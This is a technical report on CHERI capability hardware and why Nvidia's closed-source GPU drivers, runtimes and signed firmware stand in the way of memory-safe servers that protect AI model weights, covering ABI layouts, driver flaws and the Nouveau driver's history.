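# Closed-source GPU drivers and runtimes as a barrier to adopting capability hardware

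## What capability hardware asks of software, and what software a GPU needs

Capability hardware checks whether a program has the right to access memory each time it tries to. On an ordinary processor, a pointer (the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory) is just a number, and a program with the wrong number can read or overwrite whatever is stored there. A capability is a pointer that also carries bounds and permissions, which the processor checks at every use. The best-developed design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), which researchers at the University of Cambridge and the American institute SRI International built as an extension to existing processor architectures.

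CHERI targets memory-safety errors, a long-standing problem in C and C++, which leave programmers to keep their own pointers within bounds. Operating systems, device drivers and the inner parts of AI frameworks are written largely in these languages. Microsoft attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities in its products over a decade to memory-safety errors, as Schreyer notes in the thesis *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026).

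Rewriting all that code in a safer language would be slow and expensive. Recompiling the existing source code for CHERI is cheaper, but somebody has to have the source code. Servers that run large AI models mostly use graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, and Nvidia supplies a good part of the software between an AI program and its GPUs only as compiled binaries and signed firmware, so nobody outside Nvidia can recompile those parts. An operator who wants a capability-protected AI server therefore has to replace them, confine them, or persuade Nvidia to recompile them.

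### Inside a capability

On a 64-bit machine, a CHERI capability occupies 128 bits of memory, twice the size of an ordinary pointer. Watson, Richardson and colleagues explain in *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (2020) that half of it is a plain 64-bit address. The other half holds permissions (whether the holder may load data, store data or execute code), a lower and an upper bound, and a field that software can use to seal the capability, so that other code can pass it around but not use it. A separate one-bit validity tag, which programs cannot address, marks the capability as genuine. The hardware keeps one tag for every 128-bit word of memory and clears it whenever ordinary data overwrites any part of that word, and an untagged capability gives no access to anything.

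CHERI compresses a capability's bounds because two full 64-bit bounds would not fit in the space. A pointer nearly always lies inside or close to the object it refers to, so the high-order bits of the bounds mostly match those of the address. The capability stores only a short run of bits from the middle of each bound, together with an exponent, much as a floating-point number does, and the processor rebuilds the rest from the address. In the RISC-V version that Schreyer works through, the bounds take up 27 bits. Objects smaller than 4,096 bytes get exact bounds. Larger objects get coarser bounds, and for an object between 2ⁿ and 2ⁿ⁺¹ bytes long, both must fall on multiples of 2ⁿ⁻⁹. A block of one gibibyte, a plausible size for a slice of a large model, has to start and end on a two-mebibyte boundary, and the memory allocator adds padding if needed.

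Software can only derive a capability from an existing one. At boot, the processor provides the firmware with a few capabilities that cover the whole address space, and every tag in memory is clear. The firmware derives narrower capabilities for the boot loader, the boot loader does so for the operating system, and the operating system does so for each application. No step can widen the bounds or add a permission.

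In an example adapted from Schreyer, a login program keeps a 16-byte buffer for typed text at addresses 1000 to 1015 and, at address 1016, a flag that records whether the user has given the right password. The program copies input into the buffer without checking its length, and an attacker types 17 characters. On an ordinary processor, the seventeenth character overwrites the flag with a nonzero value, and the program lets the attacker in. On a CHERI processor, the copy goes through a capability that covers only addresses 1000 to 1015. The seventeenth store falls outside those bounds, so the processor raises an exception.

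The hardware stops only accesses that fall outside the bounds, though. If the buffer and the flag were two fields of one structure, the compiler might set bounds around the whole structure, and the seventeenth character could still overwrite the flag. Watson and colleagues describe bounds on such sub-objects as opportunistic. If the attacker overwrote a pointer in that structure instead of a flag, the hardware would at least clear the pointer's tag, so the program could no longer follow it.

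### Why an old binary gains little

In the login example, the compiler sets the bounds for variables on the stack, the run-time linker sets them for global variables, and the memory allocator sets them for everything else. A program built for an ordinary processor has no instructions for setting bounds. It computes 64-bit integers and uses them as addresses, and nothing in it marks where one object ends and the next begins. In the talk *About CHERI*, Moore (2025), who heads Cambridge's CHERI hardware work, simply tells programmers to recompile their code to get memory safety.

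A tool that rewrote finished binaries could do much less than a compiler can with the source code. It would have to work out which integers are pointers and how large each object was meant to be, and compilers discard most of that information. The tool could perhaps recover some of it, such as the size of each block that a program requests from the allocator.

In CHERI's pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including return addresses and other hidden pointers that the programmer never writes out. Such code has a different ABI from ordinary code. An ABI is the set of binary conventions, such as pointer size and structure layout, that compiled programs must share to work together. For a structure containing a pointer followed by a 32-bit integer, an ordinary 64-bit compiler puts the integer at byte 8 and makes the structure 16 bytes long. A pure-capability compiler puts the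 integer at byte 16 and makes the structure 32 bytes long, because capabilities must sit on 16-byte boundaries. An ordinary library that received the larger structure would look for the integer at byte 8 and read part of the capability instead. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, therefore needs a complete second set of system libraries for pure-capability programs.

Hybrid code still uses ordinary 64-bit addresses for most or all pointers. The processor checks every load and store through those addresses against a single register, which the slides *CHERI and Morello* label the default data capability. In an ordinary hybrid process, that register covers all of the process's memory, so the seventeenth character in the login example would fall within bounds and the attack would still succeed. Watson and colleagues write that hybrid code gives "little or no memory protection"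 and advise against it in general. It is useful in software that bridges old and new code. The register can also cover a smaller region, which confines the old binary as a whole. Errors inside that region go unchecked, but they cannot reach memory outside it.

When source code is available, Watson and colleagues found that the vast majority of C and C++ code needs little or no change, with exceptions such as run-time linkers and language runtimes that generate machine code as they run. Some protections also depend on the operating system. To protect against the use of freed memory, for instance, the system must hold that memory back until it has found and cancelled every leftover capability to it. CheriBSD does this for applications, but Watson and colleagues list only pointer integrity and bounds protection for CHERI Linux, and most AI servers run Linux.

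### From a machine-learning program to the GPU

An AI program reaches its GPU through a stack of libraries, a driver and firmware. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) describes the general arrangement on Linux and CheriBSD. An application calls a graphics or computing library, which sends device-specific requests to the operating-system kernel through system calls named ioctls. A vendor's low-level driver in the kernel then turns the requests into reads and writes of MMIO registers, which are device controls that software accesses as if they were memory. Nvidia's stack has the same outline, with more layers on top and a further layer of firmware inside the GPU.

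Suppose a program written with PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning framework, multiplies a batch of inputs by one of a model's weight matrices. PyTorch works out the shapes and number formats and calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. If the model is too big for one GPU, PyTorch also calls NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, to combine the partial results from several. cuBLAS contains many ready-made GPU programs for multiplying matrices. Its host-side code picks one that suits the sizes and calls the runtime of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs, to launch it. The runtime is a fairly thin convenience layer over libcuda, the user-space driver, which a CUDA program loads into its own process.

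libcuda does much of its heavy work when the program first uses the GPU. It issues a series of ioctls to set up a working context, obtain GPU memory and create command queues. The kernel module, the part of the driver that runs with operating-system privileges, carries out some of these requests itself and forwards others to the GSP firmware, Nvidia's signed program that runs on a control processor inside the GPU and does much of the driver's work. Once the queues exist, launching the multiplication usually takes no system call at all. libcuda writes the commands into memory that the process shares with the GPU, and then writes to an MMIO register, which the kernel module has made visible to the process, to signal that work is waiting. Anyone who hoped to police libcuda by intercepting its ioctls would catch the set-up and miss the launches.

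| Layer | Source published? | Who can rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, such as PyTorch | Yes | Anyone |
| Mathematics libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | No, apart from headers and some companion code | Nvidia |
| Communication library (NCCL) | Yes | Anyone |
| CUDA runtime (libcudart) | No, apart from headers | Nvidia |
| User-space driver (libcuda) | No | Nvidia |
| Kernel module | Yes, for recent GPUs | Anyone |
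| GSP firmware | No | Nvidia, which also holds the signing key |

Outsiders do use the open rows. In *Nvidia Graphics Cards work on Pi 5 and Rockchip*, Geerling describes compiling an independent developer's patch and getting an Nvidia card working on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. The Pi 5 is another ordinary Arm machine, where pointers keep their usual size, so this port provides little evidence of how hard a pure-capability build would be.

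A CHERI host could load the closed GSP firmware and the ready-made programs inside cuBLAS unchanged, because the firmware runs on the GPU's own control processor and the programs run on its computing cores. The obstacle to a CHERI port is the closed code that runs on the host, namely libcuda, the CUDA runtime, and the host-side parts of the mathematics libraries. This code shares a process with the framework and exchanges pointers with it on nearly every call. If an operator rebuilt PyTorch as pure-capability code, it could not call Nvidia's existing binaries directly, for the same reason that the two compilers above disagree about where the integer sits. The operator would have to either keep the whole process hybrid, losing most of the protection, or put a translating layer between the two kinds of code.

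### Why the host matters for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Although the GPU does the arithmetic, the host processor still matters because the weights usually reach the GPU through the host. The server reads them from storage into main memory, and the driver then arranges their transfer to the GPU. Some systems move data directly from storage to the GPU, but software on the host still sets up the transfer.

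The kernel module has the widest reach of any part of the stack. Metzger and colleagues point out that on current systems, an attacker who can run arbitrary code in the operating-system kernel can access any address in the kernel's range, including decrypted network traffic, page tables and the MMIO registers of other devices. A GPU driver adds a second route to memory because it manages the page tables that determine which memory the GPU can access. An attacker who controls those tables could give the GPU access to arbitrary memory. An IOMMU, which restricts the main memory a device can access, narrows this route, but on an ordinary server the same kernel configures the IOMMU, so it offers limited protection once an attacker controls the kernel.

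GPU drivers are also a likely entry point for attackers. One Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines of code. Metzger and colleagues cite Google's records for 2023, in which four of the nine Android privilege-escalation flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed were in GPU drivers. The Android figures come from phones rather than AI servers, but they give some idea of what happens when a very large, performance-driven driver runs with full privileges.

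Metzger and colleagues expect a pure-capability kernel to stop three of the main classes of driver flaw, which are out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes, and the use or repeated release of freed memory. They are more cautious about a driver that is malicious from the start, for example because someone tampered with the vendor's build system, since it can still use every capability within its reach. In CheriBSD, the code that handles an ioctl can reach the record of the calling process's identity, and they sketch a two-line backdoor that gives the caller administrator privileges without breaking any capability rule. Recompiling the driver is not enough to stop such an attack. The driver has to run outside the kernel or in a compartment, a part of a program confined to the memory its capabilities reach.

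libcuda calls for similar care, although it has no special privileges. It lives in the same process that loads the weights, so a memory error there can expose them without any attack on the kernel.

CHERI's checks on the host processor do not cover programs running on the GPU. Capability checks inside GPUs exist only in research prototypes, such as the single-core design in *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026).

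### CHERI processors in late 2026

No CHERI server chip is on the market in late 2026. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, found in its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that most organisations still depended on prototype silicon, development boards, early microcontrollers, or designs running on FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure to act as a processor, at much lower speed). It listed limited production silicon among the main barriers to adoption.

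The closest thing to a mass-market capability chip is ICENI, a microcontroller from the British company SCI Semiconductor. When CHERIoT (2025), the project behind ICENI's processor core, announced version 1.0 of its specification, the first chips were on their way back from the factory and SCI planned mass production for 2026. The company raised £5 million in September 2026 to scale up production, according to *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (Today's Startup News, 2026). ICENI is a 32-bit chip for embedded devices and is far too limited to host a data-center GPU.

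Two 64-bit designs could in principle grow into something larger. One is Codasip's X730, which the CHERI Alliance's *X730* listing (2026) calls the first commercially licensable CHERI-RISC-V processor. Chipmakers can license the design, and Codasip supplies it to developers on an FPGA. It executes instructions strictly in order, which makes the core simpler but slower than server cores. Its 39-bit virtual addresses cover 512 gibibytes, less than the main memory of many large GPU servers. The other design is CHERI-Mocha, an open-source system that can run Linux. lowRISC released it in March 2026 for simulators and one FPGA board, and was still looking for partners to make a chip, according to its announcement, *CHERI-Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026).

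Both are RISC-V processors, so they would need RISC-V versions of Nvidia's host software. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* lists CUDA for RISC-V among that year's announcements. Binaries from an ordinary RISC-V port would run on a CHERI core as hybrid code at best, unless Nvidia also compiled a pure-capability version.

Morello, Arm's prototype for researchers, is the only one of these machines that comes close to hosting a large GPU. Arm's preliminary manual for the board (2021) lists four CHERI-extended cores, room for two memory modules, a built-in Mali GPU and two full-length (×16) PCI Express slots, the kind that data-center GPU cards use. According to Arm's design-stage slides, *Morello SoC* (2019), the slots do not carry validity tags. A card could therefore exchange ordinary data with the host but not working capabilities, which matters little because weights are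 ordinary data.

Arm has no apparent plans for a successor to Morello. Jon Peddie Research wrote in *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* that Arm could find no commercial argument for CHERI. The CHERI Alliance now lends out the limited stock of remaining boards. When Metzger and colleagues published in 2025, Morello was the only CHERI system with a working GPU driver, and that driver was for its built-in Mali GPU. Nobody appears to have published a port of Nvidia's stack to Morello or any other CHERI machine.

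## Nvidia's open kernel modules and the work that moved into firmware

The kernel module has more access to the host than any other part of Nvidia's driver, and it is the part that outsiders can recompile, so a CHERI port would naturally start there. But the published code works only with firmware and libraries that Nvidia keeps closed, and Nvidia can change the interfaces between them with every release.

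### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia first published the source code of its Linux kernel modules in May 2022, with driver release R515. Users may choose either the MIT licence or version 2 of the GPL, the Linux kernel's licence. Both let anyone modify, recompile and redistribute the code, so the licence is no obstacle to a CHERI version.

Armstrong (2024) writes in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that R515 targeted data-center GPUs, and that support for gaming and workstation cards was still in alpha. The proprietary modules remained the default for another two years, until Nvidia switched its installers to the open modules with R560 in 2024. By then, the open modules matched or beat the proprietary ones in application performance. In the 2024 forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an Nvidia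 employee said the company switched because it was expensive to run every test plan three times, once each for the closed modules, the closed modules with GSP firmware, and the open modules.

The choice of module now depends on the generation of the GPU:

| GPU generation | Open modules | Proprietary modules |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Do not work | Required |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Recommended | Still work |
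| Blackwell and later | Required | Do not work |

Grace Hopper, which joins a Hopper GPU to Nvidia's own Arm processor, also requires the open modules. Even on older GPUs, some features work only with the open modules, including, according to Nvidia's driver README, confidential computing (which shields a workload's data from the host's operator), direct transfers from storage to the GPU, and a form of memory sharing between CPU and GPU. The main drawback of the open modules is that the GPU takes longer to start.

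The open modules are therefore a much better starting point for a CHERI port than a side project that Nvidia might abandon, because they are the code that Nvidia tests most and that its newest servers have to run.

### What Nvidia published and what it kept

The driver has five kernel modules. `nvidia.ko` has the largest job, managing the GPU's resources and answering most of libcuda's ioctls. `nvidia-uvm.ko` manages memory that the CPU and GPU share. `nvidia-peermem.ko` lets network adapters read and write GPU memory directly, which is useful in clusters. The other two, `nvidia-modeset.ko` and `nvidia-drm.ko`, deal mainly with displays and Linux's standard graphics system, so an AI server with no monitor has little use for them. The package for release 555.58.02 contains about 1.15 million lines of C, according to the *uvm.h* page in Debian Linux's online source archive.

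Nvidia builds the open and proprietary modules from the same source. According to the repository's README for release 530.41.03, mirrored on SourceForge, Nvidia processes this shared code to produce the version it publishes. At that release, outsiders could build the modules only for x86-64 and 64-bit Arm processors. Morello extends 64-bit Arm, so it is closer to a supported target than a CHERI-RISC-V core is.

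Nvidia kept everything above the kernel closed. The user-space components, including libcuda, are identical whichever kind of module the operator installs. When a user in the 2024 thread asked whether Nvidia would release more of them, the employee was "not aware of any plans" to publish other parts of the driver stack. That reply reflected one employee's knowledge, not a company commitment, but Nvidia's practice had not visibly changed by September 2026. According to its README, people who built the modules from source still had to install everything else from the binary package.

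### The processor inside the GPU

The main body of Nvidia's driver, called the Resource Manager, used to run entirely on the host. On GPUs with a GSP, it is split into CPU-RM, which is in the published kernel module, and GSP-RM, which is in the closed firmware. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes Nvidia's description of the GSP as a RISC-V coprocessor that takes over initializing and managing the GPU.

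Nvidia moved this work to the GSP gradually. At driver release 470, only a few products used the GSP by default, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*. By release 575, it was the default on every GPU from the Turing generation onward, according to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The proprietary module can still do the work on the host if an operator turns the GSP off. The open modules require the GSP, so they do not support GPUs older than Turing. Nvidia has probably found it easier to publish the driver's host code because so much of the hardware-specific logic is now in the firmware.

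When a server starts, the kernel module finds the GPU on the PCI Express bus, maps its MMIO registers and loads the firmware file for that GPU's architecture. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on the file before running it, as *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes for recent models. The firmware then initializes the rest of the chip.

After that, a typical request from libcuda goes through these steps:

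1. libcuda issues an ioctl, for example to create a command queue.
2. The kernel module copies the parameters out of the process's memory and checks that the caller owns the objects it names.
3. If the request concerns only things that the host manages, the module carries it out. Otherwise it packs the parameters into a message for the firmware.
4. The module places the message in a command queue in memory that the GSP can read.
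5. The firmware does the work and writes its answer to a status queue.
6. The module copies the answer back to libcuda.

The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes the format of these messages. Each has a queue header, a second header with the number of the function to run, and then the parameters. A message can fill at most 16 memory pages, or 64 kibibytes at the usual page size, and the driver splits anything longer. The kernel module can only wait for the answer. In the forum thread *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a user posted a log in which the module waited four seconds for the firmware to free an object, then timed out with an error. The user had tried to turn the GSP off, but the driver still reported a firmware version.

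The part of the driver that runs on the host still does the work that matters most for the host's own memory. It allocates main memory for the GPU, maps GPU memory and MMIO registers into processes, handles page faults on shared memory, and stops one process from accessing another's objects. Recompiling it for CHERI would therefore protect the code that matters most for preventing theft through the host.

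The firmware would still run on a core without capabilities. A flaw in it could expose whatever is in GPU memory, and faulty or malicious firmware could send the host malformed replies. A pure-capability kernel module would at least fault if such a reply led it to access memory outside an object's bounds.

The closed firmware also fixes the layout of every message. A CHERI port can change structures that stay within the kernel module, but anything it places in the command queue must keep the size and field positions that Nvidia's compiled firmware uses. The same is true on other operating systems. According to Nvidia's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, the company's driver for FreeBSD, the parent of CheriBSD, also uses GSP firmware, which is packaged in separate kernel modules.

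### Why all three parts must come from one release

Nvidia's open kernel modules work only with user-space libraries and GSP firmware from the same driver release. Nvidia controls the code for all three, so it can add a field to a structure or renumber a command at any time, as long as it updates them together. If a new release added a 32-bit field near the start of a structure, an older libcuda would put each later value four bytes too early, and the kernel module would misread those values.

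The driver checks for such mix-ups. In Debian's *nv-ioctl.h*, a copy of an Nvidia header from about 2022, one ioctl carries a version string in a 64-byte field, and the module reports whether it recognises the version. The header also defines relaxed and override modes for this check. Overriding it would let mismatched parts communicate, but would not make their structures match.

The Linux kernel's developers try hard to keep its system calls compatible with old programs, but Nvidia has made no such promise for its driver. The employee in the 2024 thread confirmed that the company does not intend the open modules for inclusion in the main Linux kernel, so nobody outside Nvidia will keep the interface stable for users.

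Suppose a small team has adapted release A of Nvidia's open kernel modules to CHERI, and then a new GPU or CUDA version requires release B. The team has to port its changes to B's source, check every structure that changed, test the result with B's closed libraries and firmware, and repeat this for release C. Nvidia publishes its source largely as a snapshot of each release, so the team would see one large change rather than the many small ones that produced it.

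The team could stay on release A and copy security fixes into the kernel module by hand, since the source of each kernel fix is public. But only Nvidia can fix A's libcuda and firmware, and it eventually stops updating old releases.

Keeping pace with Nvidia's driver releases is already hard for people who make far smaller changes than a CHERI port would require. In June 2026, the package page for Debian's *nvidia-open-gpu-kernel-modules* still showed release 550.163.01 in the distribution's development version, although Nvidia had been issuing releases numbered 580 since at least the previous October. Debian's volunteers may have had reasons other than workload for the delay. According to pkg.go.dev's *nvgpu* (2024), the developers of gVisor, Google's sandbox for containers, maintain a code package solely to track the ABI of Nvidia's kernel driver.

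### Passing an address to a capability kernel

A CHERI server could run Nvidia's existing libcuda as hybrid code on a pure-capability kernel. The library would still send ordinary 64-bit addresses to the kernel module, which would need capabilities for those addresses before it could use them.

One of Nvidia's real structures shows the problem. The number that identifies a Linux ioctl has 14 bits for the size of the accompanying structure, so it cannot describe one of 16,384 bytes or more. For larger requests, libcuda sends a small structure that says where the real one is. It contains a 32-bit command, a 32-bit size and a pointer:

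| Field | Ordinary 64-bit build | Pure-capability build |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Bytes 0–3 | Bytes 0–3 |
| Size | Bytes 4–7 | Bytes 4–7 |
| Padding | None | Bytes 8–15 |
| Pointer | Bytes 8–15 | Bytes 16–31 |
| Total | 16 bytes | 32 bytes |

Suppose libcuda has prepared 20,000 bytes of parameters at address 1,000,000. It fills in the 16-byte structure and issues the ioctl. A kernel module that was recompiled without other changes would use a 32-byte structure. It would probably reject the request, because the ioctl number gives the size as 16. If it went ahead, it would read the pointer from byte 16, past the end of what libcuda wrote. The data there would almost certainly have no valid tag, so the module could not use it as a pointer.

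#### How the headers declare pointers

The size of the structure depends on how Nvidia declares the pointer. If the field were a fixed 64-bit integer, its layout would be the same in both builds. Nvidia instead uses its own type, `NvP64`. In Debian's *nvtypes.h*, another older copy of a published header, `NvP64` is a C pointer on 64-bit builds, so a CHERI compiler would widen it to 128 bits. On 32-bit builds, Nvidia makes it a 64-bit integer so that 32-bit and 64-bit code agree on where each field goes.

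A porter could reuse that second definition and declare `NvP64` as an integer on CHERI, which would keep the 16-byte layout. But the driver also uses the type for pointers to its own kernel memory, and those would lose their tags if they passed through a 64-bit integer. The porter would therefore need separate types for addresses that arrive from user space and for the kernel's own pointers.

The same header has macros that would break even if the layout didn't change. `NV_PTR_TO_NvP64` converts a pointer to a 64-bit integer and back, and `NvP64_PLUS_OFFSET` does its addition on 64-bit integers. Both are harmless on an ordinary processor, but on CHERI each would produce a value with the right address and no tag. Another macro, `KERNEL_POINTER_TO_NvP64`, goes through `uintptr_t`, the standard C integer type for holding a pointer. CHERI compilers make that type wide enough for a whole capability,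 so this macro should work unchanged.

The shared-memory module's test requests, in a copy that DragonFly BSD hosts, instead store addresses as plain 64-bit integers, which stay the same size on CHERI. The ABI is therefore inconsistent in how it stores addresses, and a porter would have to check it structure by structure.

#### Rebuilding the capability

A compatibility layer between libcuda and the kernel module could translate the request. Nobody appears to have written one for this driver, but the rules for deriving capabilities largely settle how it would have to work:

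1. It reads the structure in its old 16-byte form and finds the address 1,000,000 and the size 20,000.
2. It takes a capability that covers only the calling process's memory.
3. It moves that capability's address to 1,000,000 and narrows the bounds to bytes 1,000,000 to 1,019,999.
4. It removes permissions that the request does not need, such as the right to execute code.
5. It passes the result to the kernel module, which uses it to copy the parameters.

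The compressed format can express the bounds in this example exactly, because an object of this size needs both bounds to be multiples of 32, and they are. If they weren't, the layer would have to round them outward by a few bytes or copy the data some other way.

Step 2 provides most of the protection. If a buggy or hostile library sent the address of kernel memory, the layer could not turn it into a usable capability, because the hardware never lets a derived capability extend beyond its parent's bounds. The bounds in step 3 protect against mistakes in the kernel module. If the module tried to copy 30,000 bytes, the processor would stop it at the end of the buffer.

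The layer has to rely on the length that libcuda sends, though. If the buffer were 200 bytes long and libcuda sent a length of 20,000, the layer would build a capability for 20,000 bytes, and the module could overwrite the process's other data without causing an exception. A compiler and allocator create capabilities that match real objects, whereas the layer's capabilities would match only the lengths that an old binary supplies.

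The 20,000 bytes may contain pointers, and the layer would have to know where. Debian's *nvos.h* defines many of the driver's requests, and they vary widely. The general control request grows from 32 bytes to 48 in a pure-capability build, and contains a pointer to another block whose format depends on the command. A request to read or change driver settings has three pointers, each with its own length. A request for event data has a pointer with no length, so the layer would need to know the size of an event record. The request to unmap memory carries an address mainly to tell the module which mapping to remove. A newer control format allows no embedded pointers and places its parameters straight after a short header, so at least the header would need no translation.

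This work is more tedious than difficult, but it has to be redone whenever Nvidia changes the structures. If Nvidia compiled libcuda as pure-capability code, most of this work would be unnecessary, because libcuda could send real capabilities with real bounds.

### Flaws in the driver, 2025 and 2026

Researchers and Nvidia have disclosed enough flaws in the driver over the past two years to assess how much CHERI would help. Several are memory-safety errors, though CHERI's bounds checks would not stop all of them.

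Quarkslab, a French security company, described two flaws in the open modules in October 2025. The first was in code that maps memory for sharing. The code treated all memory as belonging to a GPU, and Nvidia fixed it by skipping some operations for memory that does not. The second, CVE-2025-23280, was a use-after-free, in which the driver kept using memory after releasing it. It involved a pair of functions that the driver calls at the start and end of many operations. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23280 (GCVE-0-2025-23280)* (2025) lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible results. EGI, a federation of research computing centers in Europe, warned in *CRITICAL risk NVIDIA use-after-free vulnerabilities* (2025) that an exploit was already public, and gave its sites eight days to patch or otherwise protect their machines or face suspension.

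Nvidia fixed another 14 flaws across its GPU software in May 2026. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, the most serious was CVE-2026-24187, also a use-after-free in the Linux driver, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

Bounds do not stop a use-after-free, because a leftover capability to freed memory still has a valid tag and correct bounds. To stop one, the kernel would have to revoke leftover capabilities to its own memory, which CHERI Linux does not yet do. These two flaws would therefore remain on CHERI Linux, but they would be harder to exploit. An attacker who filled the freed memory with chosen data could not plant a working pointer there, because the data would have no tags.

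Bounds would have helped more against GPUBreach, an attack from the University of Toronto that became public in April 2026. It relies on Rowhammer, an effect in which repeated access to some memory cells flips bits in their neighbours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers used it to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the GPU's memory. To take over the host as well, they needed memory-safety flaws in Nvidia's kernel driver. CyberInsider identifies these as out-of-bounds writes and names the test card as an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* notes that the attack worked with the IOMMU switched on.

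In a pure-capability module with tight bounds, those writes would raise an exception. The likely result is a crash instead of a takeover, a large improvement for an operator worried about theft. But the GPU half of the attack would still succeed. If the model's weights were in that GPU's memory, the attacker could read them there without taking over the host.

| Flaw | Kind | Would CHERI stop it? |
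|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23280 | Use-after-free | Only if the kernel also cancels leftover capabilities |
| CVE-2025-23282 | Race condition | Only if the race leads to an access that breaks a capability rule |
| GPUBreach's driver flaws (2026) | Out-of-bounds writes | Yes, given tight bounds |
| CVE-2026-24187 | Use-after-free | Only if the affected code is pure-capability and the system cancels leftover capabilities |
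| CVE-2026-24190 | Missing permission check | No |

A race condition, as in CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23282 (GCVE-0-2025-23282)* (2025), occurs when two operations overlap in an order the programmer did not expect. It may or may not cause a bad memory access. The last flaw in the table is a logic error, which stack.watch's *GPU Resource Leak in NVIDIA Display Driver Kernel Mode Layer* (2026) classes as a failure to check whether a user is allowed to do what they ask. On capability hardware, the driver would still grant such a request, using valid capabilities.

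### Memory that the CPU and GPU share

CUDA can give a piece of data the same address on the CPU and the GPU, so that a program can hand the GPU a pointer without translating it. Nvidia's headers define a setting for this that lets libcuda choose the exact CPU address at which the kernel module maps memory. In a pure-capability process, an address alone gives no access to memory, so the kernel would also have to return a capability for the new mapping.

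Validity tags are a harder problem. No published experiment has tested them with an Nvidia GPU, but much of their behavior can be inferred from how tags work. The GPU does not support tags, so the host must treat anything the GPU writes to main memory as ordinary data, which clears the tags there. This prevents the GPU from forging a capability, though its writes can destroy existing ones.

GPU memory has no tags. On some systems, the CPU can access it directly through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. A program that stored a capability there would read back the right 128 bits without the tag. The operating system could mark those pages as unable to hold capabilities, so that the program failed when it stored the capability rather than later, when it tried to use it.

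Migration is more troublesome. The driver can move a page of shared memory to the GPU when the GPU needs it, then back when the CPU does. Any pointers in the page would lose their tags in the process. If the page held a linked list, the CPU would fault on the first pointer it followed. A page containing only model weights would be unaffected because it has no pointers.

Programs that explicitly allocate shared memory through CUDA could keep pointers out of it. Heterogeneous memory management, which works only with the open modules, removes that option by letting the GPU use memory from the program's ordinary allocator, where pointers are common. A CHERI kernel could keep any page that contains tags from moving to the GPU, or give up the feature altogether. It could also record the capabilities before a page leaves and restore them when it returns, but it would first have to check that the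 GPU had not changed those 128-bit words. If the GPU had altered an address or a set of bounds, restoring the tag would make the forged capability valid.

Tags aside, structures that contain pointers would have different layouts on the CPU and GPU, because Nvidia's GPU compiler gives a pointer 8 bytes and a pure-capability CPU compiler gives it 16. Today's CUDA programs can share such structures unchanged. Programmers could work around the mismatch by declaring the pointer fields as 64-bit integers and rebuilding capabilities on the CPU when needed. Large arrays of weights wouldn't need this change, but the program's records of where those arrays are might.

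## Nouveau, NVK and Nova: independent drivers that depend on signed firmware

Linux has included Nouveau, an independent driver for Nvidia GPUs, for more than 15 years. A graphics and computing library called NVK runs on top of it, and kernel developers, some of them at Nvidia, are writing a successor to Nouveau called Nova. All three are open source, so anyone could try to recompile them for CHERI. But none can make full use of a recent Nvidia GPU without firmware that Nvidia has signed, and none provides CUDA.

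### Learning to program an undocumented GPU

Nouveau began in June 2005 with one developer and had about half a dozen by the time Marchesin (2007) described it in the talk *Nouveau*. Nvidia had published no specifications, so the developers ran its proprietary driver and recorded what it did. An early tool, REnouveau, ran small graphics tests and checked which of the card's registers changed, according to Nouveau's page on it. Nouveau's list of later tools includes MmioTrace, which records a driver's reads and writes to MMIO registers from inside the kernel, and Valgrind-mmt, which intercepts the traffic between a program and the driver.

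If one test draws a red triangle, the next draws the same triangle in blue, and only one value differs between the two recordings, that value probably sets the colour. The developers built a database of registers from many such comparisons. They did not disassemble Nvidia's binaries, and they said this kept them within the terms of Nvidia's licence.

By December 2009, Nouveau worked well enough on a subset of Nvidia's cards for some Linux distributions to ship it (Linux Foundation, 2009), and it entered the main kernel around then. The recordings were enough because any software could control those GPUs by writing the right values to the right registers, which is not true of later GPUs.

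### What Nouveau lost, and what it got back

Nvidia began to require signed firmware with its second generation of Maxwell GPUs, sold from 2014 as the GeForce GTX 900 series. A modern GPU contains several small control processors. On these cards, some of those processors ran only code that Nvidia had signed, and only that code could use some functions of the chip. Nouveau's developers could therefore no longer write their own firmware to replace Nvidia's.

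At first, Nouveau could not accelerate 3D graphics on the new cards. Nvidia engineer Courbot (2016) released the first usable files in February 2016, apologizing for the delay, in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*. With these files, Nouveau could start the graphics engine but not the power management unit, the processor that controls clock speeds and fans. In a talk that September, Nouveau developer Herbst (2016) listed fan control on these cards as missing because it required signed firmware for that unit.

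Raising the clock speed without control of the fan risks overheating the card, so Nouveau left the clock at the speed set at startup. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* described that speed as usually very low. The next generation, Pascal, had the same restriction.

| GPU generation | Signed firmware for 3D? | Clock control under Nouveau | Fan control under Nouveau |
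|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, first Maxwell | No | On most cards | Yes |
| Second Maxwell | Yes | No | No |
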